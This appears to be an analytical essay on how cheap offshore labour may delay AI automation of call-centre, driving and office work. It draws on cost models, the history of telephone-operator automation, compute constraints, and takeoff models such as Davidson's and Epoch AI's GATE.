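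| Halving time of AI's cost | r = 1.5 | r = 12 | r = 12, with 5% American checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 months | 2 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 5.4 months | 3 months | 19 months | 26 months |
| 16 months | 10 months | 58 months | 79 months |

The estimates therefore range from two months to about five years, or to six and a half years with the checking included. The middle row is probably the most accurate, since AI has been able to answer simple queries for some time and the price of older abilities falls more slowly. On that basis, the cheapest Filipino agents would stay competitive for one and a half to two years after AI matched an American.

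That period has probably started for many simple queries, and for some it may be over. It would last much longer if Gartner were right that the cost of a resolved query will rise. The estimate also fails if the American checking share reaches one-twelfth, or 8.3 per cent, because checking alone then costs as much as the cheapest agent.

Small firms may have to wait longer than the table suggests. If a firm handles only a million queries a year, the engineers who maintain the AI could add $1 to the cost of each query, so the AI might not be cheaper than the cheapest Filipino agents even if computing were free.

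### Why driving is different

Offshore workers don't compete with driverless taxis the way they compete with chatbots, because a driver in Manila can't take a passenger across Chicago. The relevant wage is therefore the local one. A driverless taxi also needs a car, sensors and a computer, whose prices fall far more slowly than the price of an AI answer. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI has been falling 18 times faster than the price of lithium batteries, which takes almost five years to halve in their comparison.

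Each Waymo car drives about 67 hours a week, again assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour. If the equipment that replaces the driver costs $80,000 and lasts five years, it costs about $4.60 per hour of driving. Remote assistance from the Philippines, at $6 an hour for each worker, adds about 35 cents. Cleaning and charging the car might add $2 per hour of driving in an American city and 25 cents in a city in a poor country.

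| Driver's cost per hour | Cost of going driverless | Wait if equipment halves in price every 37 months | Every 58 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $6.95 | None | None |
| $3 | $5.20 | 35 months | 55 months |
| $1.50 | $5.20 | 87 months | 137 months |

The $80,000 and the wages are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact amounts. The same car saves a lot of money in a rich city and loses money in a poor one, as in Zeira's model. Where drivers earn $1.50 an hour, the wait is between 7 and 11 years. If the whole cost of the equipment halved as fast as Roodman and Bye's price of AI, the wait would be about eight months.

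If a car carries passengers for only half as many hours, its equipment costs more than $9 an hour. That is still less than an American taxi driver on $24, but the wait for the car to become cheaper than a driver on $3 would grow by one halving time, or three to five years.

Low pay can delay driverless taxis in rich cities too, if migrants or displaced office workers are willing to drive for less. In this example, they would have to accept under $7 an hour, so low pay protects drivers in Chicago much less than drivers in Manila. Call-centre workers in the two cities, by contrast, compete with the same machine and with each other.

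## Whether replacement is gradual or abrupt once AI is cheaper

Suppose a thousand identical firms each pay an offshore worker $2 to handle a customer query, and AI would cost $2.03. If the cost of AI halves every six months, it will fall to about $1.98 within a week. All thousand firms then have the same reason to switch, so all their workers lose this work in the same week, although AI has become only 5 cents cheaper. Under the break-even rule, replacement is always abrupt when there is only one task, one wage and one kind of firm.

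Worldwide call-centre employment has so far fallen only about 5 per cent from its 2023 peak. AI may already be cheaper than a person for resetting a password but still cost ten times as much for resolving a disputed insurance claim. How abruptly AI replaces workers depends on how much the ratio of AI to human cost varies between tasks, and on how fast the cost of AI falls.

### When costs differ from task to task

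A firm has reason to switch a task to AI once AI costs less than the cheapest person suitable for it.

In one simple model, the logarithms of these ratios follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Logarithms suit the problem because cutting costs by a given factor takes the same time whatever the starting point. The standard deviation, s, measures how spread out the tasks are. About two-thirds of tasks have a ratio within a factor of 10 of the median if s is ln 10, and within a factor of 2 if s is ln 2.

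Let g be the yearly fall in the logarithm of AI's cost, so that a fourfold fall (the same as halving every six months) means g = ln 4. Let m be the logarithm of the middle task's ratio today. The share of tasks for which AI is cheaper after t years is

share = Φ((gt − m) / s)

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The share is 10 per cent at 1.28 standard deviations below the middle and 90 per cent at 1.28 above it. Moving from one to the other therefore takes

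T = 2.56 × s / g

If costs fall fourfold a year, that is about 4.3 years when s is ln 10, and AI becomes cheaper for 24 per cent of tasks in the busiest year. When s is ln 2, it is about 1.3 years, and AI becomes cheaper for 68 per cent of tasks in the busiest year.

| Yearly fall in AI's cost | 10% to 90% replaced, s = ln 10 | 10% to 90% replaced, s = ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.3 years | 8 months |
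| 4-fold | 4.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 40 per cent | 11.6 years | 3.5 years |

These figures are illustrations. Nobody seems to have measured s across office work, and the true distribution may not be bell-shaped.

Svanberg and colleagues' computer vision estimates allow a rough calculation for one kind of AI. Doubling the value of the labour saved raised the share of work worth automating from 23 to 30 per cent, which would fit a spread of about ln 25. In their simulation with costs halving every year, the share reached 50 per cent in about four years, which would fit a spread of about ln 40. At these spreads, replacement would take six or seven years if costs fell fourfold a year. But much of the spread came from differences in firm size, which matter less for general models that firms pay for per use, so the spread for routine office work today is probably narrower.

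### Whether cheap labour makes the end more abrupt

Cheap labour doesn't by itself make replacement more sudden. If people will do every task for an eighth of the domestic price, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is eight times higher for every task. With AI's cost falling fourfold a year, the whole transition starts 18 months later but takes just as long. Cheap labour makes the end of the transition more abrupt only if it brings the ratios for different tasks closer together.

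Offshoring could make replacement more abrupt. Bookkeeping, transcription and customer chat may pay quite differently in Chicago but about the same in Manila, where the same graduates could do any of them. Once AI can do an hour of such work for the Manila wage, all three jobs are at risk at the same time.

The effect is limited, however, because AI's cost still varies from task to task. If human costs and AI costs vary independently, each with a spread of 1 on the logarithmic scale, the combined spread is √2 (about 1.41), and replacement takes 2.6 years when AI costs fall fourfold a year. If offshoring removed all the variation in human costs, replacement would still take 1.8 years.

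Offshoring can also make replacement more gradual, since firms can send only some tasks abroad. Without offshoring, AI would take 1.3 years to go from doing 10 to 90 per cent of a set of tasks with a spread of ln 2. If workers abroad do half of those tasks for an eighth of the price, AI takes over that half 18 months after the other, and going from 10 to 90 per cent of the whole set takes about 2.3 years.

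A better argument for an abrupt end is that one general model can do many different jobs. A new release may make fewer mistakes in bookkeeping, translation and claims handling at once, which would suddenly lower the cost per accepted task in all three. If a single release brought a whole year's fourfold fall in that cost, up to 68 per cent of tasks could pass break-even on the same day with the narrower spread, or up to 24 per cent with the wider one.

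Low wages may delay the switch to AI but also make it faster once it starts. While insurers in Manila still prefer human clerks, insurers in richer countries will be paying vendors to connect AI to claims records and fix the early faults. By the time AI costs less than a Filipino clerk, insurers in Manila may be able to buy a finished product.

Contracts make replacement more gradual. If firms have signed three-year outsourcing contracts that end on evenly spread dates, only a third of them can switch in any one year without paying a penalty, even if they all reach break-even on the same day. With a spread of ln 2, such contracts would lengthen the transition from 1.3 years to a little over two and a half. Integration can cause similar delays if many firms need the same few engineers at once.

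Firms also need different levels of quality from the same kind of work. A toy shop might accept an AI that gives the wrong answer to one customer in 50, while a bank answering questions about mortgages might not accept one in 1,000. Both jobs would count as customer service in employment statistics, but AI may break even at the bank years after it does at the shop. British hand-loom weavers, for instance, were all poorly paid by the 1830s, yet their final decline took about 30 years, partly because power looms couldn't weave every kind of cloth equally well.

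Cheap labour seems more likely to postpone replacement than to make it much more abrupt. Abrupt replacement is most plausible within a single large employer or outsourcing company, where thousands of people do the same task to the same standard.

### The American telephone operators

A machine can replace workers suddenly in each place but slowly across a country, as happened with telephone operators. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. By the 1920s AT&T, the main American telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Mechanical switches let callers dial numbers themselves, which eliminated almost all of the operators' work.

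*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the switch to dial telephones in nearly 3,000 cities. In cities of up to 100,000 people, AT&T typically converted all subscribers at once. The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

The whole country took much longer to convert. Mechanical switching was invented in 1889, and AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. By 1940 only 332 of the cities had made their first conversion, although dial exchanges served over half of the American network by then. A witness or report at congressional hearings that year warned that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". AT&T converted its last exchange, on an island off California, in June 1978.

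AT&T was enormous, could raise capital easily, knew about automatic switching and made its own equipment, so lack of money or knowledge can't explain its delay in replacing operators. One reason Feigenbaum and Gross give in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2023) is that AT&T had built its whole business around the operators, including its prices, accounting, billing and dealings with customers. Replacing them meant changing all of these, and adapting the switches to the company as well. The paper calls the operators' work an "integral task", meaning one that many other tasks depend on.

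The other reason is that machines saved much less in small towns. Each new subscriber adds a possible connection with every existing one, so an exchange with 500 subscribers has about 125,000 possible pairs, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Manual switching became very hard to manage in big cities, and AT&T wanted machines mainly to slow the rise in its costs there. In a small town, a few operators could cope. Machines became worthwhile in smaller places only as the equipment improved and the towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed installation.

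In terms of the model above, exchanges varied widely and the machine's relative cost fell slowly. If the spread were ln 3 and the relative cost fell 5 per cent a year, for example, adoption would take 55 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate either number. They don't attribute the delay to low pay, although higher pay for operators would presumably have made the machines worth installing in small towns sooner.

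AI will probably replace workers less abruptly in each workplace than the dial telephone replaced operators in each city. AT&T had to convert a city's exchange and its telephones together, whereas a firm can start by giving AI 5 per cent of its queries and add more if that goes well. Feigenbaum and Gross also think local operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs at risk from automation today will.

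AI could spread across a country much faster than automatic telephone exchanges did, because AT&T had to build and install machinery for every exchange, while an AI company can serve a new customer from the data centre it already has. But as with telephone operators, a firm may have to reorganise work before it can replace the people doing it, for example if the clerks who answer queries also spot fraud, calm angry customers and know which records are wrong.

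### What became of the operators

Women's surnames often changed when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women by matching census records to family trees from a genealogy website. They then compared telephone operators in cities that switched to dial with very similar working women in the same cities, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

Ten years later, the operators who had faced automation were less likely to be operators or to have any job. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. Older women were especially likely to have stopped working. Many women left paid work at that age anyway, and the losses would have been larger if they had not.

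Younger women who reached working age after the change did much better. Operator work had provided about 2 per cent of jobs for their age group, and because staff turnover was high, its loss may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15 per cent of them. Yet their employment rate did not fall. More took jobs as typists and secretaries, which paid about the same, or went into lower-paid work such as serving food. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had left few employers hiring.

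The cities did not all change at once, which probably helped. An economy that loses one kind of job in a few cities each year can find other work for people more easily than one that loses many kinds everywhere. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this by keeping the total amount of automation fixed and changing only its speed. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in the slow version and 4.4 years in the fast version, nearly the same as the 4.3 years in the example with a spread of ln 10.

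In Levy Yeyati's model, displaced workers need retraining, and the retraining system can handle only 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, the share displaced in the worst year of the slow version. In the fast version, displacement peaks at more than three times that rate. A queue builds up, wages fall in the jobs that retrained workers enter, and the share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent. The faster change would be worth these losses only if AI eventually raised labour productivity by 7.2 per cent.

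The size of the effect depends heavily on how quickly governments and firms can add training places, which is hard to know. The slow version is also calibrated to 8 per cent, so only the increase comes from the model.

Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion with a model that has no retraining queue. In their simulation, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts the hours that firms hire by 4.6 per cent. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hired hours dip by only about a quarter of a per cent. AI makes products cheaper, which lets firms sell more, but the sudden gain cuts hours further because existing firms take time to expand and new ones take time to hire. If firms could expand instantly, total hours would not fall in either case.

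### Why AI can't undercut every worker at once

So far, the price of AI has not limited how many firms can use it. But the supply of chips is limited, and Citadel Securities argued that heavy demand would raise the price of compute until some firms stopped buying. Scarce compute therefore tends to sell for close to the value of the labour it replaces, however little it costs to run.

Suppose that AI can do three kinds of work, that each needs the same amount of compute per hour, and that an hour costs $1 to run:

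| Work | Hours a week | Cost of a person per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Law and software | 20 million | $100 |
| American office work | 50 million | $30 |
| Offshore office work | 80 million | $5 |

If data centres can supply only 15 million hours of AI work, law and software firms outbid everyone else and the price stays close to $100 an hour. Between 20 and 70 million hours, the price is about $30, because American offices are the lowest bidders that still get any. Offshore workers start losing jobs only when capacity passes 70 million hours and the price drops to $5. The price can't fall to $1 before capacity passes 150 million hours, and until then some offshore workers keep jobs that AI could do for a fifth of their pay.

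How long this protection lasts depends on how fast capacity grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grows faster because it benefits from better memory as well as faster calculation, since chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory when generating an answer. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity in the example would grow from 20 to 70 million hours in 10 months and reach 150 million 6 months later. At 2.6-fold a year, those steps would take 16 and 10 months.

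Limited capacity also sets a minimum length for the transition. If every task needs the same compute, going from 10 to 90 per cent of the work takes nine times as much compute, or about 1.4 years at 4.6-fold annual growth. That is longer than the 1.3 years in the model with a spread of ln 2, so a shortage of chips could slow such a transition slightly. With a spread of ln 10, differences between tasks would matter more than the shortage. Capacity would slow the transition further if the last tasks needed much more compute than the first, or if new uses of AI took up most of the chips.

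Demand seems to be outgrowing supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the number of tokens people wanted was growing about 10-fold a year, while the number chips could produce with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI expected large models to become more expensive to use. Anthropic had already reduced how much customers could use at busy times, which is another way to deal with a shortage. The demand estimate is rough because it relies on token counts from Google and others that mix large and small models, and some of the growth came from falling prices.

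Epoch AI did not expect ordinary users to lose access, because they could move to smaller models that would soon match today's best. Flight noticed similar switching when AI bills rose. This matters for cheap workers because a small model can often do their tasks.

### How many workers the chips could replace

*Counting AGIs* argues that the effect of AI as capable as a person would depend on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed a lot, people could run only a few and the world would barely change at first, but if each needed little, hundreds of millions could start work at once and the change would be sudden. Adding a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be like nearly doubling the American workforce.

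Many outcomes between these are possible, however. If computing capacity allowed a million AI copies at first and grew 4.6-fold a year, reaching a hundred million would take about three years. Only a large, sudden fall in the computing each copy needs would avoid that delay.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the next wave of chips could run. It estimates the number of chips from projected 2025 to 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. With today's best models, agents running day and night could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion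 agents, matching the hours of 8 billion employees.

These figures count hours of work, not output. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies. As a rough illustration, suppose a fifth of the chips serve paying customers, an agent does as much in an hour as a person, and half of its results are usable. The best models would then produce as much usable work as 14 to 70 million people, or 70 to 350 million if agents worked five times as fast. Slow data centre construction could also delay some of the chips.

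The Philippine outsourcing industry employs 1.9 million people, far fewer than even the lowest of these figures. A compute shortage can therefore protect those workers only if other customers are willing to pay more for nearly all the available compute.

Low wages don't guarantee that workers will be replaced last. Chip owners want the most revenue per chip, and low-paid workers' tasks may need far less computing than high-paid workers' tasks. Going by Li and Bye's totals, the chips that run one agent on a top model could run very roughly 10 to 60 agents on a cheaper model. If each of those agents replaces a worker who costs $5 an hour, together they are worth $50 to $300 an hour, compared with $100 for a single top-model agent that replaces a lawyer. So a firm with limited compute would not always replace the lawyer before the data-entry clerks, contrary to what Citadel Securities' argument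 would imply.

The compute shortage could also turn into a glut. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. On recent trends, their revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If customers spent that $1 trillion and the companies sold all this capacity, prices would have to fall by 60 to 80 per cent. Cheap workers who had kept their jobs because compute was scarce could then lose that protection quickly. The companies might instead leave chips idle or use more of them for research, which would keep prices higher.

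### Would poor countries lose the advantage of cheap labour?

If machines become cheaper than the cheapest workers, countries that compete on low wages may lose their main way of earning money from richer ones. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that almost every country that industrialised after Britain began with textiles, because making them takes many workers and fairly simple machines. Poor countries could sell clothes abroad only because their labour was cheap. If automation makes labour much less valuable, the essay concludes, "the main ladder by which poor countries become richer would collapse".

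The essay predicts that replacement will be abrupt. Buyers don't care whether a person made their socks, so the whole market should move to robots as soon as they are cheaper than workers. Rich countries would lose an economic reason to admit migrants at about the same time. Some poor countries would be left exporting natural resources, and their governments would have little reason to share the money if extraction needed few workers.

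The most effective reply to the essay is a reader's comment that progress in AI has mostly been with text and images, which is weak evidence that a robot will soon sew more cheaply than a worker in a poor country. Cost calculations support this. If a robot already matched the cost of an American worker on $24 an hour, and its cost fell 20 per cent a year, it would take more than 12 years to match a garment worker abroad on $1.50 an hour. Differences between fabrics and designs would probably make the change more gradual still.

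The claim is more convincing for work delivered online, which software can replace without expensive new equipment. On the earlier estimate, the cheapest call-centre agents stay competitive for only one and a half to two years after AI matches an American agent. India and the Philippines could therefore lose much of their wage advantage in routine services while garment factories elsewhere keep theirs.

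Scarce compute would soften the loss of work in poor countries. As long as chips are more profitable in other uses, people there can keep the tasks that nobody wants to use compute for, even if AI would be cheaper to run. But this protection could be weak for online services if small models can do the work on very few chips.

Poor countries can use cheap AI too, and the essay accepts that it could lower the cost of health care, education and expert advice, and help firms produce for customers at home. Another reader suggests that communities could pool money for a few robots and use the earnings to buy more. These benefits are good reasons to doubt that poor countries would become poorer overall, but they don't directly replace export earnings. A clinic in Nairobi that uses an American model, for example, still has to pay for it in foreign currency.

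Most of the income from the chips themselves would probably go elsewhere. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A firm in a poor country can buy AI over the internet at about the same price as other firms, but low wages no longer give it an advantage over firms closer to the customer.

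How much this harms workers would depend on whether other employers nearby were hiring. Young American women found other jobs after the telephone exchanges automated because offices and restaurants were hiring. If most of the call centres in a Philippine city lost their American clients within two years, local shops and restaurants would lose customers just when the call-centre staff were looking for work.

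## What slower deployment does to the speed of takeoff

If a call-centre company keeps its human agents for another two years because they cost less than AI, some of AI's effect on the economy arrives two years late. This slows takeoff as a whole only if AI developers need the company's business to keep improving their models, or if the economy loses a lot of output while the company waits.

### Automation and growth in Davidson's model

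Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is old for the field, but people still use it as a reference point. For instance, Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* compares its most extreme scenario with Davidson's model.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured progress by the *effective compute* that goes into the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

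Davidson guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 per cent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Takeoff lasts as long as developers take to increase effective compute by that much.

AI helps them cross it faster in two ways. When AI does some of the research on algorithms and chips, both improve faster. When AI works in the rest of the economy, it raises output, which increases the money available for training.

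With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasted about 12 years if people did all the work and about 5 if AI helped. Using no AI at all, even in AI research, would therefore lengthen takeoff by about 7 years in this model. Cheap labour must have a much smaller effect, because it doesn't stop AI developers from using their own models.

The wider economy contributes little to the speed-up. In one of Davidson's examples, AI raises economic growth from 3 to 7 per cent a year, and spending on training grows 4 percentage points faster as a result. If cheap labour cancelled all the extra growth for two years, spending would be about 8 per cent lower. Effective compute in the model grows roughly threefold a year even without AI's help, so the lower spending would set developers back by less than a month.

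*Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, uses wages mainly to weight tasks. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020, so an hour of legal work at $100 counts as much as 20 hours of data entry at $5. Indian IT exports and Philippine outsourcing together bring in about $240 billion a year. Even if all of that revenue were wages, the two industries would make up only about half of 1 per cent of the world's total pay, which Davidson put at roughly $50 trillion.

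Davidson's model does not compare the cost of using AI for a task with human wages. Davidson left out that cost because renting enough computing to match a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour, by a rough estimate, and was getting cheaper. That is far less than an American professional earns, but it is near the top of the pay range for Filipino call-centre agents. Davidson acknowledged that AI might be very expensive when it first becomes able to do a task, and that in that case it would make more sense to track when automation becomes profitable.

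A cheap-labour delay would be easy to add to the Full Takeoff Model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model calculates output separately for ordinary goods and services, chip research and algorithm research. The delay would limit AI's share of the work in goods and services but not in either kind of research.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives the wider economy a much larger role. In this model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary investment, chips, and research on better chips and algorithms, to maximise people's consumption over time.

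More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. Below a threshold C₁, AI does only the small share f₀ that it does already. At C₂ it can do everything. In between, the share rises with the logarithm of effective compute C:

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₁) / (log C₂ − log C₁)

For example, suppose AI can do 10 per cent of tasks when effective compute is C₁ and all of them when it is C₂, which is 10,000 times C₁. At 100 times C₁, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, AI can do 55 per cent.

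The planner then runs "digital workers" on these tasks. Their number equals the compute available for running AI divided by the compute each one needs. They raise output, and the planner invests part of the increase in more compute.

In GATE, AI doesn't do research. Algorithms and chips improve only as the planner spends more money on them, so nearly all the acceleration comes through the economy's output. A delay in deployment should therefore slow takeoff more in GATE than in Davidson's model. The planner looks ahead, though, which reduces the effect. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a benefit that arrives two years late is still worth 91 per cent as much, so most investments would remain worthwhile.

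Epoch AI's model has no wages or prices and treats all workers as equally productive, so it has no cheap human substitutes for AI. To include them, it would need labour costs that differ between tasks and a rule that AI takes over a task only when it becomes cheaper than the people doing it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) does this in its *catchup growth technical note*, which models how AI might affect rich and poor countries. There, the cost of labour in each country is the wage divided by the worker's productivity, and machines take over as their costs fall below it.

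### AI research has few cheap workers

Developers have little reason to delay automating AI research. Davidson estimated in 2023 that only tens of thousands of people worked on the algorithms behind the best AI systems, and their pay is very high. If no cheaper person can do the work, the wage ratio r is 1 and the delay is zero, because the delay is h × log₂(r), where h is the time AI's cost takes to halve. Even if a developer found equally good researchers for 60 per cent less, hiring them would delay automation by only about four months if h were 3.2 months.

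AI is already speeding up this research. METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmarks since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

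The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index also measures well-specified tasks, which AI is best at. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

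Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In METR's original data, time horizons had doubled every four months, and the new report adds tasks that take people far longer. Long research tasks are expensive when people do them. If a researcher costs $150 an hour, a 40-hour task costs $6,000, which would pay for several failed attempts by AI and a lot of checking.

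The same report found that AI was weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. What AI can't yet do, rather than cheap labour, may keep people in AI research for longer, since low-paid workers probably couldn't design those tests either.

### What developers lose when customers keep their workers

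When AI developers lose customers to cheap human labour, they have less money for chips, but they can put the chips that would have served those customers to other uses. Which effect is larger depends on who pays for the chips.

Suppose the AI industry has 100 units of compute, with 60 used by customers and 40 by research. If cheap workers keep 10 per cent of the market, customers use only 54 units and developers lose 10 per cent of their sales.

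If sales pay for all the compute, developers can afford only 90 units. Research gets the 36 that customers don't use, which is 10 per cent less than before. If sales pay for half and investors pay for the rest as planned, developers can afford 95 units. Research then gets 41, slightly more than before.

If compute for research grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for raw computing power, these changes translate into time as follows:

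| Share of compute that sales pay for | Cheap workers keep 10% of the market | Cheap workers keep 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Research 6 weeks behind | Research 4½ months behind |
| 60% | No change | No change |
| 50% | 9 days ahead | 4 weeks ahead |

In this example, slower deployment holds back research only if customers pay for a larger share of the compute than they use.

The 10 per cent column probably already overstates the effect of cheap labour. If AI did a third of the $240 billion of Indian and Philippine work at half the price, AI companies would earn $40 billion a year from it. That is 4 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion they will take in by the end of 2027 on Li and Bye's trend. Other low-paid office work would add to this, but most of it is in places where firms pay little for software.

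The example leaves out how investors would react. If cheap labour slowed AI sales, investors might wrongly conclude that AI is less capable than they had thought and invest less, which could slow research by much more than the lost sales alone. GATE has an optional setting a little like this, in which the planner is unsure how much AI will ever be able to do and learns from how much of the economy it has automated so far.

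However, if an industry spends less on chips, the number it gets may fall by a smaller percentage than its spending. GATE assumes that the cost of adding compute rises faster than the square of the pace of expansion, partly because chip factories take about two years to build. If the cost rose only with the square, a 10 per cent cut in spending would reduce the number of new chips by about 5 per cent.

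Developers also lose data when firms keep human workers. An AI system that answers a million queries leaves a record of its mistakes. As Tawil notes, current models don't learn from feedback by themselves, so the developer has to collect these records and use them to train a better system. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes data as an input, so neither can show how much this loss matters.

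Slower deployment probably holds AI back most in the work it isn't being used for. Records of insurance claims help AI handle insurance claims, but they do little for AI research, where developers produce their own records every day. Developers can also buy examples of claims that people have handled. AI therefore learns the most from deployment in jobs with rare problems that only come up in real use, such as driving.

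### Replacing cheap workers adds little output

Suppose a task costs $10 with an American worker and $2 with an offshore one, so a firm saves $8 by sending it abroad. When AI's cost falls to $2, switching from the offshore worker to AI saves nothing. If AI's cost then halves every six months, switching saves $1 per task after six months and $1.50 after a year, and it can never save more than $2. The firm has already made at least four-fifths of the possible saving by offshoring.

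Replacing expensive workers saves much more than replacing cheap ones. If AI now costs as much as a lawyer who charges $100 for a task, and its cost halves in six months, it will then save $50 per task. The tasks that people keep because their labour is cheap are therefore mostly ones that the economy would gain little from automating yet.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace workers but hardly more productive than they were. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. The shop employs three fewer people, and if each person costs $30,000 a year and each kiosk $21,000, its annual bill falls by 5 per cent, from $120,000 to $114,000.

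Even that saving may not raise output. If the three cashiers find no other work, the shop sells the same groceries as before and the economy produces nothing extra. GATE allows for two extremes, one in which displaced workers move immediately to tasks that AI can't do, and one in which they never work again. Output grows more in the first case because those tasks limit how much everything else can expand.

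Davidson's model shows how strong this limit can be. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half and do twice as much of it, so total output doubles. Output can then reach at most about 8 times its original level, however much AI does on its own tasks, because people still do the other half.

Unlike tasks that AI can't do, the tasks that cheap workers keep can be automated if wages rise enough. Suppose a growing economy needs ten times as many insurance claims processed. Manila can't supply ten times as many clerks at the old wage, so their pay rises until AI becomes cheaper. If pay doubles, AI breaks even sooner, by the time it takes for its cost to halve. Low wages can hold back automation only while there are enough low-paid people to do the work, so they are unlikely to hold back rapid growth for long.

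Even if AI did all $240 billion of the Indian and Philippine work for free, and everyone it displaced produced as much elsewhere, world output would rise by only about a quarter of 1 per cent.

### A delay can shorten impact takeoff

Impact takeoff is the period from when AI is actually used in 20 per cent of economic tasks to when it is used in more than 95 per cent. Delaying the start of this period shortens it, and delaying the end lengthens it.

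Suppose AI becomes able to do 20 per cent of tasks this year and 95 per cent in four years. If cheap labour delays deployment by two years for the early tasks and six months for the later ones, impact takeoff lasts two and a half years instead of four. Davidson noted that deployment delays in general could shorten takeoff in this way, because firms may adopt stronger AI faster than weaker AI.

The delay could shrink if AI research keeps accelerating. At a wage ratio of 8, the delay is 18 months if AI's cost halves every six months, but 9 months if it halves every three. It is unclear whether AI's cost has started to fall faster, because METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were becoming more capable, not how quickly they were getting cheaper.

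Cheap workers could also be among the last to lose their jobs, which would lengthen impact takeoff. But if tasks are weighted by pay, workers who together earn less than 5 per cent of the world's wages can't delay the 95 per cent mark, however long they keep working.

### Is AI research enough for a fast takeoff?

People who expect a fast takeoff mostly expect it to come from AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" (AI far more capable than people). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

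Davidson is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (2026), which breaks the process into steps. Better models do more research, which adds to the total research effort, which then produces better models. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. They were weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers also need compute for experiments. A twofold speed-up without more compute rules out the strongest versions of this worry about compute, but compute could still run short later.

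If compute limits research, slow sales of AI could even speed it up. A developer short of chips could run experiments on the ones its customers don't use, as long as investors kept paying for them.

Others expect the pace to depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Tawil quotes, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Acemoglu thinks neither economic theory nor the data supports forecasts of extraordinary productivity gains soon. Part of their case is that even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may still need a person to check everything it does. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that it was no surprise that models had done badly on METR's open-ended tasks.

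Cotra is describing how capable AI will become, while Narayanan and Kapoor are describing what it will change. Both could be right for a few years if developers built extraordinarily capable systems that most firms were slow to use. They disagree more directly about whether such systems would themselves remove the obstacles to their use, for example by checking their own work or reorganising a firm's records.

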